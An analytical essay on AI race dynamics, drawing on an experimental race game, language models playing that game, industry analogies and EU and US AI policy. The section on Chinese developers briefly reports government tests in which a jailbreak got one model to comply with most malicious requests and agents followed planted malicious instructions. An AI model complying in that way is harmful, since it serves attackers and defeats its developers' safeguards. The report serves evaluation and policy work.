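In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han recruited people online and paid them to play a technology race between two companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 units more than a safe one, whatever the rival did. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

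The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser kept the smaller sums from each round and never faced a setback.

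Unsafe choices were tempting even at the highest risk. Suppose two players in the 90% group play nine rounds. If both always choose Safe, they tie and earn 59 units each. If one chooses Unsafe once, that player wins 110.4 units but has a 10% chance of losing them, and the rival gets 8.6. The winner's expected payoff is therefore about 99 units.

Before collecting data, Domingos and Han predicted that the 90% group would choose Safe more often than the 60% group, and that people's taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, would affect how they played. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The researchers added the 10% group later, after noticing that people's play didn't match their first model, and that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

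### What the players reacted to

After these predictions failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Patterns found this way are more likely to be flukes than the results of a planned test are. The researchers estimated how each circumstance changed the odds of an unsafe choice. The odds are the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe.

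| Circumstance | Coefficient | Odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The rival has just chosen Unsafe, and the player Safe | +0.607 | Multiplied by about 1.8 |
| Each step ahead, after both chose Safe | −0.296 | Multiplied by about 0.74 |
| Each step ahead, after the player chose Unsafe and the rival Safe | +0.170 (−0.296 + 0.466) | Multiplied by about 1.2 |

The rival's last choice mattered most. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time after seeing the rival do so. A rival's safe choice likewise made a safe reply more likely, which suggests that caution spreads between rivals as readily as carelessness.

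The size of this reaction is uncertain, however. The researchers had originally planned a type of analysis that gives each pair of players its own average tendency. In that analysis, the coefficient falls to 0.282 and is just short of significant (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent reaction may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs. But Domingos and Han matched players at random, so those differences may have come partly from players copying each other early on.

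The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being ahead made players more careful only after both had chosen Safe, and that result was barely significant (p = 0.048). It was not significant when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the calculation (−0.238, p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, a lead no longer made that player more careful, because the interaction of 0.466 more than cancelled the effect. In a simpler calculation that ignores these differences, players who were ahead were no more careful than those behind.

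Fast players also tend to get ahead because they choose Unsafe, so it is hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the effect of the habits that put a player there. Domingos and Han therefore describe their coefficients as associations rather than causal effects.

### Private risk and shared hazard

The players in this game risked only their own earnings and lost nothing when a rival had a setback. In Stafford and colleagues' model, leaders sometimes hurry to prevent a rival's disaster. The players had no reason to do so because the game had no shared hazard, meaning a disaster that harms everyone no matter who causes it.

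The rules also made gambling unusually low-risk for followers. Unlike an AI developer in second place, a player too far behind to catch up faced no setback but still earned the extra 1.4 units for each unsafe choice. Such a player could sensibly choose Unsafe for the money, without any fear of falling behind.

Everyone in the experiment had exactly one rival, so the results can't show how much more carefully people would have played alone. The players also had little at stake, and no customers, regulators or staff to answer to. The experiment is much stronger evidence that competitors react to each other's conduct than that a close follower makes a leader careless.

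### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, 2026) compares the human participants with seven language models that played the same game. The models played very differently from each other. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
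| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

A researcher who used a single model to stand in for human developers could therefore reach almost any conclusion. Even a model with a similar average could be a poor substitute. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human rate, but its choices depended much less than people's did on what its rival had just done. Of the seven models, Claude Sonnet 5 reacted to its rival most like people did, but it chose Unsafe far less often. Individual models also tended to repeat a few patterns of play, while the human participants as a group showed all eleven the researchers identified.

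Adding competitors didn't steadily increase unsafe play. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs race harder as more join, until they reach full speed. But the payoffs and instructions also changed with the number of players, so the comparison is only a weak test of that model.

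In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was first. The pattern reversed when its instructions described the company's executive as comfortable with risk. Pham and colleagues think the reversal may arise because models that often choose Unsafe are more likely to take the lead, the same problem that complicates the human results.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game, since a model can make plausible choices without knowing its position in the race. The researchers tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round had changed the race only 22% of the time.

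Pham and colleagues also reconstructed the predictions of Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population. At the model's main settings, players choose Unsafe 98% of the time when the maximum risk is 60% and 2% of the time when it is 90%. Human participants chose Unsafe equally often at both risk levels. Domingos and Han could match the human results more closely only by assuming that players often chose almost at random. Formal race models may therefore overstate how strongly real developers would respond to a change in risk.

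### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

Credit rating agencies judge how likely companies are to repay their debts. Investors use the ratings for free, while the rated companies pay for them and prefer high ones. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the American market, but a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of bond ratings in a typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

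The credit rating agency Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this difference to study how the two established agencies responded to Fitch's growth between 1995 and 2006. It is unusually relevant to AI because it measures the leaders' conduct as a follower gained market share.

The established agencies' ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one firm in five had a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time and controlled for its finances, the effect fell to about one firm in nine and became less statistically certain.

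S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting which firms would default. In one calculation, when Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as safer investments, compared with 2.2 times when Fitch's share was high.

Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the agencies' reason to protect their reputations. An agency that refuses to inflate a client's rating gives up some income now to look trustworthy later. Doing so is less worthwhile if a rival is likely to take much of the later business. It can also take many years to discover that a rating was too generous, because companies often issue bonds that last 10 or 20 years.

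One objection is that Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were already changing for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn found no link between its growth and either profits or the demand for debt. Company accounts also did not become worse at predicting default where Fitch was strong, as they might have if those industries had become harder to judge. Bae, Kang and Wang later re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), using the same measure of competition and further controls for other factors that could explain both Fitch's growth and the ratings. The American evidence as a whole remains ambiguous.

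The effect may also depend on who the follower is. Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2021) studied government debt ratings from 2000 to 2016 in *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. DBRS seems to have been relatively lenient, so the leaders didn't simply copy a less careful follower, and may have wanted to distinguish themselves from it.

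Becker and Milbourn mention two other markets where competition appears to have helped. Ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P entered a market that another agency had dominated. Competition also seems to improve the work of stock analysts, who earn their money indirectly from the investors who use their advice. Those investors can soon see whether the analysts' short-term predictions were right.

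### Garages that test car emissions

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private garages to run it. The state fixes the price, so a garage can't offer discounts, but it can attract drivers by passing cars that ought to fail. It may then earn much more from later repairs. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

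*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests conducted at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. One more competitor within 0.2 miles raised a facility's pass rate for similar cars by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on which other differences the study controlled for. At the lower estimate, one more competitor led facilities to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

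The first competitor had roughly three times the effect of a typical additional one. Pass rates kept rising, by smaller amounts, until a garage had about six rivals. If AI developers behaved similarly, a first serious rival would affect their safety conduct more than a sixth would.

Busy areas might have higher pass rates for innocent reasons, such as better-maintained cars. Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, as well as the neighbourhood. They also made two comparisons that are harder to explain away:

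- Some facilities test only their own organisation's vehicles, so they can't lose drivers to a neighbour. Their pass rates didn't rise when they had more garages nearby.
- Mechanics could manipulate the test more easily for cars from 2000 or earlier. Each additional rival raised the pass rate for these cars by about 0.25 percentage points but had almost no effect on newer cars.

New garages responded most strongly to competition. Each nearby rival raised a new garage's pass rate by about 0.29 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for an established one. New garages had few loyal customers, and 40% of them closed within a year. With no rivals nearby, however, new garages were stricter than established ones. This fits the idea that a follower takes risks because it might otherwise lose, although Bennett and colleagues measured how new garages were and how many rivals they had nearby, not how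 far one garage was behind another.

The established garages became more lenient too, but by only about a quarter as much. An incumbent with a secure customer base may have more to lose from being caught. In 2010, the state inspected garages nearly 7,000 times, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

### Rushed work in structural biology

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Several teams may study the same protein, and the first to publish usually gets most of the credit. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists weigh the benefit of spending more time improving their work against the risk that someone else will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists rush these projects the most and do their poorest work on them.

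Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether competition lowers the quality of research, using the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures with objective measures of each structure's quality. Structures that had looked more promising beforehand attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster but at lower quality. Hill and Stein estimate that fixing the low-quality structures added since the data bank opened in 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

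To test whether promising proteins are simply harder to study well, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing first. The relationship between a project's promise and poor quality was weaker among these scientists, as we would expect if competition causes much of the problem. But the study compares more and less contested projects, so it can't show whether the leading team or the one behind it rushes more.

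Of the three cases, this one most closely resembles a decision about how long to test an AI model, because it involves a direct trade-off between time and quality. It also suggests that people may rush even when losing isn't disastrous. A companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that teams beaten to publication were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. They received less attention than the winners, but the contest was not winner-takes-all. Frequent changes of leader in AI may therefore reduce the pressure to hurry without removing it.

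### How much carries over to AI

These industries differ in who suffers from careless work, what buyers can see and who checks the results. AI differs from one safety problem to another in the same ways:

| Case | Who bears most of the harm | What buyers can see | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | Investors | The issuer sees the rating at once, but its accuracy may take years to emerge | US regulators recognise certain agencies |
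| Emissions tests | People who breathe polluted air | The driver sees whether the car passed | The state inspects garages |
| Structural biology | Scientists who later use the structures | Readers can see measures of quality | The data bank measures quality |
| AI that misreports its work | Mostly the customer | The customer can often discover errors | Customers and independent testers |
| AI that helps attackers | Mostly other people | The customer notices blocked requests, but not prevented attacks | Some governments require safety policies or test models |

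Competition most clearly did harm when paying customers wanted leniency and other people suffered from it. The closest AI equivalent is a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Legitimate users may find it irritating, and they gain little themselves when it stops an attack. A rival with weaker filters could therefore put pressure on a leader. But competition could make developers more careful about deception, because business customers dislike it.

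New York's garages couldn't compete by charging less, which made leniency more valuable to them. AI companies can compete on price, speed and many kinds of ability, so they can respond to a rival without weakening a safeguard.

Making quality visible may help, but it isn't always enough to prevent rushed work. The Protein Data Bank measured the quality of every structure, but scientists still rushed because being first brought rewards that better work didn't. Published safety scores would probably influence AI developers only if customers, staff or regulators penalised poor scores.

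The emissions study gives more support to testing that firms can't easily manipulate. New York inspected every garage, but competition still encouraged garages to be lenient with older cars. Competition had almost no effect on the testing of newer cars, for which the rules left less room for cheating. A law that requires AI developers to follow their own safety policies leaves them a lot of discretion, especially if they can decide which risks are acceptable. A specific test run by outsiders would be harder for competition to weaken.

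The industry studies are a poorer guide to how developers handle the risk of catastrophes that could destroy them too, because a garage owner doesn't expect one badly tested car to put every garage out of business. The comparison is much closer for everyday misuse, where the company may lose customers by being strict and the misuse does it little harm.

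## Regional developers behind the frontrunners

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, only the closest rival limits how careful the leader can be. Mistral is far from being that rival, since its best model trails several Chinese open-weight models as well as the American ones. Yet it helped shape a law that now binds OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in Europe. American politicians also cite Chinese developers, which are months behind, when they argue about how strictly to regulate American companies. So a distant follower may influence the leaders through governments even if they aren't worried about its products.

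### Mistral's products

Little evidence suggests that Mistral's products affect the leaders' safety conduct. When leading companies hurried in the episodes described earlier, they mostly named each other as rivals. Mistral also depends partly on customers who want a European supplier. One reader of Silicon Continent, a newsletter about Europe's economy, thinks that companies forced by regulation to buy a European product are critical to Mistral. OpenAI couldn't easily win those customers anyway, so it wouldn't lose them by testing a model for another month.

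Mistral's open-weight models add little to the marginal-risk argument for weaker safeguards, because stronger Chinese models are also available to download. Mistral has had much more influence through law.

### The fight over the AI Act in 2023

The EU's AI Act began as a law about uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In June 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted to add duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks. But the national governments also had to agree to the final text.

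Mistral was then two months old. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that Mistral had 22 employees but soon gained access to senior officials in Brussels and Paris. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had called for more AI regulation while in office. The German start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries in Berlin between June and November. It wanted the law to cover AI applications but not the models.

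Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, made the same case in public. At a conference in October, he compared models to programming languages and said that the people who build applications with them should make them safe, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). In a November statement quoted by Willison (2023), he wrote, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage."

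The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* disputes that a model is only a component, pointing out that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models. Mensch's comparison also fits some dangers better than others. A hospital that uses a chatbot for diagnosis can check whether its diagnoses are accurate. But if a model can find security flaws on request, the company that trained it is much better placed to discover and limit that ability than a small firm building an app on it.

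The dispute came to a head that month:

- On 9 November, France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models, a term that largely overlaps with general-purpose models. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, attributes this sudden change to pressure from national AI companies. Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting two hours early.
- On 18 November, the three governments circulated a joint paper. Rinke, in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, quotes its call for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".
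- On 27 November, the talks were still stuck. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that the three governments had rejected a Spanish compromise with graduated duties.
- In December, after 36 hours of negotiation, the two sides reached a deal.

The deal kept some binding rules. Every developer of general-purpose models must meet transparency requirements, such as documenting its models. Developers have stricter duties for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, because the law presumes that these models pose a "systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Corporate Europe Observatory says GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold in early 2024.

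Critics thought the deal left too much out. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal affairs site, argued that the law should have required all foundation models to undergo red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Mensch, by contrast, called the final Act "perfectly manageable".

### How help for a regional champion reaches the leaders

Governments can relax a rule for a regional developer by exempting smaller developers or by weakening the rule for everyone, but only the second approach helps the leaders.

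Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict duties begin at 10 units of computing power. A regional developer uses 20 units to train its best model, and the leader uses 200. If the government raises the threshold to 50, only the regional developer escapes the duties. If the government instead drops a testing requirement or delays it by two years, the change benefits both. A threshold becomes less reliable if the leader learns to train equally capable models with much less computing power.

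The joint paper of November 2023 would have weakened the rules for everyone. The International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, warned that ordinary businesses using AI would face government regulation while a few large technology companies regulated themselves. The December deal avoided part of this problem by using a threshold that initially applied to the leader but not to Mistral.

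A rule weakened to help a company can also stay weak after that company changes its business. Aleph Alpha's founder told Bloomberg in September 2024 that having a European language model was no longer enough to support a business, and the company turned to helping customers use AI. The concessions Germany had sought for the company remained in the law.

### Would the leaders have got their way anyway?

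The American companies were already lobbying for weaker rules before Mistral existed. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, revealed that OpenAI did this while publicly calling for stronger safeguards. In September 2022 it told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Microsoft and Google had taken a similar position, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023), which quotes the investigation. Several of OpenAI's proposals made it into the text that Parliament approved in June 2023, according to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Lobbied the EU To Water Down AI Regulation*.

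But that text still included duties for model developers, and the three governments turned against those duties only in the autumn. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". It also cites the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who reported that many people involved had noticed the big American companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing their "dirty work".

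In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Some Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. But the two companies needn't have coordinated. If a French start-up was already making the argument to a sympathetic French government, Microsoft didn't have to make it itself.

Mistral's own effect is hard to measure because the American companies would probably have lobbied harder without it. But a minister can more easily defend weaker rules as help for a national company than as a favour to Google. Mistral and Aleph Alpha were probably responsible for much of the governments' change of position, but less responsible for the final text.

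The American companies needed less help in 2025, when experts were drafting a code of practice on how developers could comply with the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that developers shouldn't have to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. The next draft made doing so optional. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US government also sent a letter opposing the code.

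A source at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted outside evaluation and risk reduction, but had resisted copyright rules far more. That fits the earlier point that some safety duties place little burden on a developer, whereas a copyright rule could deprive it of much of its training data.

### Mistral and the attempted delay

Mensch's position had softened by March 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reports that he considered the Act premature and too focused on technology, but "in a workable state". He thought Europe had bigger problems, including its fragmented market.

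On 3 July, however, he joined the heads of Airbus, ASML and other large European companies in asking for a two-year delay. The text published by the EU AI Champions Initiative covers the rules for general-purpose models, which were due to apply a month later, and the rules for high-risk uses. He was again asking to relax the rules for everyone, and a delay would have helped the American leaders at least as much as Mistral.

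The Commission refused, according to the law firm King & Spalding, and published the code on 10 July. MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that Mistral had already agreed to sign the code when OpenAI became the second leading AI company to do so the next day. OpenAI followed too quickly for Mistral's acceptance to be a likely reason for its decision, though that acceptance may have made it harder for richer companies to call the code unworkable.

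Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, pointed out that more than 40 of Europe's largest businesses had asked for a delay, and said Meta shared their concerns. His post, quoted by Mondaq, is the clearest example of an American company using European firms' complaints to defend its position. It doesn't show that the complaints changed Meta's decision, since Meta's top lobbyist had already said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes.

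### What the rules require in 2026

In 2026, a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for many high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, as the National Law Review notes. The result is close to the opposite of what the three governments wanted in 2023, because developers of the most powerful models already have binding duties, while many companies that apply AI to sensitive tasks have more time.

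The Commission could start enforcing the model rules on 2 August 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The unit responsible for evaluations had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

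So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had recently, where the incidents affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

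These questions are most likely to affect disclosure. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. A legal duty to report such incidents would be an improvement even if it didn't slow anyone down. But the strictest duties rely on companies' descriptions of their own work. Uuk reports that several civil society groups told EU leaders in an open letter that the Commission needs the capacity to check those descriptions.

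A company can also avoid the rules by staying out of Europe. Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold a new model from the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. Withholding a model protects Europeans from some direct risks, but the developer can still train and release it elsewhere. The law is more likely to change a leader's conduct worldwide when it covers work the company does once for all its customers, such as testing for dangerous capabilities.

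### Europe's choices

Europeans disagree about whether to build a competitor to the American AI companies. They argue mostly about prosperity and independence, but either choice could also affect how carefully the leading developers behave.

| Strategy | Why leaders might become more careful | Why they might become less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Build a public frontier laboratory | It could develop better safety methods and show that caution is affordable | It adds another competitor |
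| Build many more data centres in Europe | Europe could bargain over the terms on which leaders use them | Leaders get more computing power and may demand lighter rules in return |
| Stay behind the frontier and adapt open models | Cheap alternatives reduce the profits from being first | Leaders may have to move faster to stay ahead of the cheap alternatives |
| Rely on market access and regulation | Every developer that sells in Europe has the same duties | Leaders may lobby against the rules or withhold products |

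The best-known proposal for a public laboratory takes its name from CERN, the European particle physics centre. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues propose spending €30–35 billion over three years, mainly on computing power. The laboratory's core mission would be to make AI trustworthy, which they consider an unsolved scientific problem. They argue that Europe can't leave this to "foreign, profit-driven companies" or solve it with regulation alone.

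A cautious laboratory could relieve the pressure on the leaders, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model suggests, but only if it had a real chance of winning. Such a chance would be a long way off. When Juijn and colleagues wrote, the EU's public supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024. A laboratory that never caught up would not frighten the leaders or reassure them much. In Gan's model, even an equal competitor adds less danger once the field is crowded.

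A regional developer's safety research could be useful sooner. A method for detecting deception doesn't have to be developed on the best models, as long as it works on them. The leaders could adopt it without losing ground to each other, since it would be public. But some safety research requires frontier models, and a laboratory without them would need the leaders' cooperation.

The laboratory's other goals might make it less cautious. Juijn and colleagues also promise economic growth and better defences against foreign threats, and governments that had spent €30 billion for those reasons might judge the laboratory mainly by how far it had narrowed the gap with the leading developers. Those developers would then see it as they see any other rival. One of the proposal's co-authors has since moved away from the idea of a publicly funded effort to compete at the frontier, according to a comment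 in Silicon Continent.

*Europe 2031*, a scenario inspired by *AI 2027*, makes a more urgent case for European capacity. A Semafor journalist who worked on it writes that Europe has only one company anywhere near the frontier and a fraction of the United States' 25 gigawatts of AI computing power. In the scenario, Europe risks becoming an economic backwater that depends on foreign AI. The main proposal is to build data centres in Europe quickly, with American partners if necessary.

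European governments would gain influence over the leading companies if they offered sites and electricity only to those that met strict safety conditions, but they would be more likely to offer lighter rules if they competed with each other to attract data centres. Either way, the extra computing power could speed up the companies that are already ahead.

The newsletter Silicon Continent recommends that Europe keep its options open, partly by "staying several tiers behind", which it could do by adapting open models. One reader expects most customers to choose older, cheaper versions eventually, and thinks this will make competition fiercer. Another argues that open models already force the leaders to reinvest everything in staying ahead.

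Followers with cheap models could therefore either speed the leaders up or slow them down. They make the second-best or last year's model less profitable, which gives a leader more reason to hurry. But if customers are content with older models, being first is worth less. Gan's model suggests that followers would have to match the leaders almost immediately to remove the reason to race, and Europe would deliberately stay further behind than that.

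The strategy also depends on other developers' models. In a comment, the CERN proposal's co-author doubts that Europe can count on Chinese open models, which seem to be falling further behind the leading American models. The comment cites a May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Europe can regulate the leading developers without catching up to them, because they want to sell to its single market. That market has more than 450 million people, according to a Mistral AI policy paper. But a weak domestic industry gives European governments a reason to relax the rules, as it did in 2023. In the same paper, Mistral asks the EU to simplify its digital laws and delay new rules until the relevant standards are ready. A stronger European industry might need less of this help, or it might have more power to demand it.

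Europe also has some influence over hardware. The Netherlands has blocked ASML, the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, from selling those machines to China. This has probably done more to hold back Chinese developers than anything Mistral has released, and so helped to preserve the American lead.

### How careful are the Chinese developers?

Chinese developers, who are closer to the frontier than Mistral, have a mixed record on safety, though critics often describe them as reckless. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were among 17 Chinese companies that signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, including a pledge to test their models for dangers. Chinese law also requires developers to register public chatbots with the authorities and test them before launch, although these tests focus on political and other prohibited content.

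Regional developers have published less about catastrophic risks than the frontrunners, and several have no frontier safety framework on METR's list. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek haven't signed the EU's code of practice either, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The AI Act still applies to any models they offer in Europe.

American government tests found weaker safeguards in DeepSeek's models than in American ones. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safety training, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Agents based on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents based on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

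DeepSeek gave a more favourable account in *Nature* that month. It rated the safety of its R1 model as moderate, similar to an early version of GPT-4o, and said that the filters in its own service made R1 considerably safer. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without those filters, so CAISI's comparison is a fair guide to the open model but not to DeepSeek's app.

These results are more than a year old, and DeepSeek has released stronger models since. The danger from weak safeguards has grown with the models' abilities. Epoch AI, for example, used GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on Firefox. Some developers outside China also have weak safety conduct. When the Future of Life Institute graded eight developers in December 2025, xAI and Meta got grades in the D range, as did the three Chinese companies.

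### What Americans use the Chinese example for

American companies and officials cite Chinese developers in support of different policies. Some, like the lobbyists and politicians described earlier, cite them to argue against domestic regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to protect AI companies from differing state laws, partly to help them stay ahead of China.

Some leading developers want to hold the followers back. In early 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other in the company's tests of whether models would reveal information useful for bioweapons. He didn't consider the model dangerous yet, but thought later ones might be. He used China's progress to argue for stricter controls on chip exports, not for weaker safeguards at home.

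Officials also present the same rivals as weak in one argument and strong in another. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, welcomed CAISI's 2025 findings as proof that American AI was far ahead and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Bessent later said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Both claims could be true, but the first weakens the second, because the further behind Chinese developers are, the longer American companies could pause without losing their lead.

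### Has it changed American policy?

Some American AI safety rules loosened as Chinese developers came closer to American ones, but the timing often doesn't fit Chinese competition as the cause. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI safety order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. His party had promised six months earlier to repeal it, so R1 can't have been the reason.

The argument about China also did not always prevail. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. California's governor vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in September 2024, before R1 appeared, and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. The milder terms may have mattered more than developments in China, but a stronger Chinese follower didn't prevent the law from passing.

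In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China, which is strange if his government's overriding concern was to stay ahead. Days later he signed an order against state AI laws, citing American dominance in AI. Both decisions are easier to explain as help for American companies than as a response to a dangerous rival, which supports sceptics who see the race as an excuse.

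Events in the summer of 2026 are the strongest evidence that close competition does not always reduce caution. Chinese open-weight models were only about four months behind, yet the US government delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and took Anthropic's newest models offline. Officials evidently thought some dangers justified giving up part of the lead.

The Chinese example may still have influenced decisions that left no such record, such as bills that legislators never introduced. It seems to be most persuasive to people who already oppose regulation. Its effect on the companies is easier to see in open-weight models, the one area where Chinese developers compete with them directly. DeepSeek's success helped push OpenAI to release an open-weight model.

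## Whether a leader and its followers can agree to slow down

A follower may be racing only because the leader is, and might slow down if the leader did too. Whether it would slow down depends largely on how dangerous the race is and how much each side can see of the other's work. When Bessent argues that America can't pause because China won't, he assumes that the follower will race whatever the leader does.

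### When two firms would slow down without a treaty

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change their development speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm's capability does at full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the best system is at or below the threshold. Above it, the risk continues, even during a pause, until the threshold catches up.

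Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always race. In the other, which they call pacing, the firms follow these rules:

- The follower races until it draws level.
- The leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either safety or the follower catches up. That distance can be zero, and if safety is very far behind, the leader never pauses.
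- Once the firms are level, they advance at the same speed as safety. If they are a little above the threshold, they wait for it first, but if they are too far above it, they race.

A follower that is still racing may still be willing to slow down later. Its racing even makes a pause more attractive to the leader, because the leader won't have to wait as long for the follower to catch up. The leader cares more about what the follower will do once they are level than about whether it is racing now.

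A pattern is stable if neither firm can gain by departing from it alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by 3% and lowers its rival's by 2%. Safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. The model then gives three cases:

| Monthly risk above the threshold | What is stable | Why |
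|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Racing only | When both race, their profits grow by an extra 0.5% a month, which outweighs the risk |
| 0.5% to 1.5% | Racing or pacing | Both prefer pacing, but a firm that slows down alone loses 1.5% a month in growth |
| Above 1.5% | Pacing only | A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if the follower keeps racing |

In the middle case, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slightly ahead of its rival considers slowing down until the rival draws level. The leader prefers to slow down if the rival would then stop racing too, but it races if the rival would keep going, because slowing down would then cost it about 1.5% of its expected profits.

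An agreement could therefore work in the middle case simply by changing what each firm expects the other to do. The firms don't need a court to enforce it, because each can threaten to race forever if the other breaks it. The follower's ability to resume racing helps deter the leader from breaking the agreement.

Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research moves faster and when firms care more about future profits. But if the risk grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

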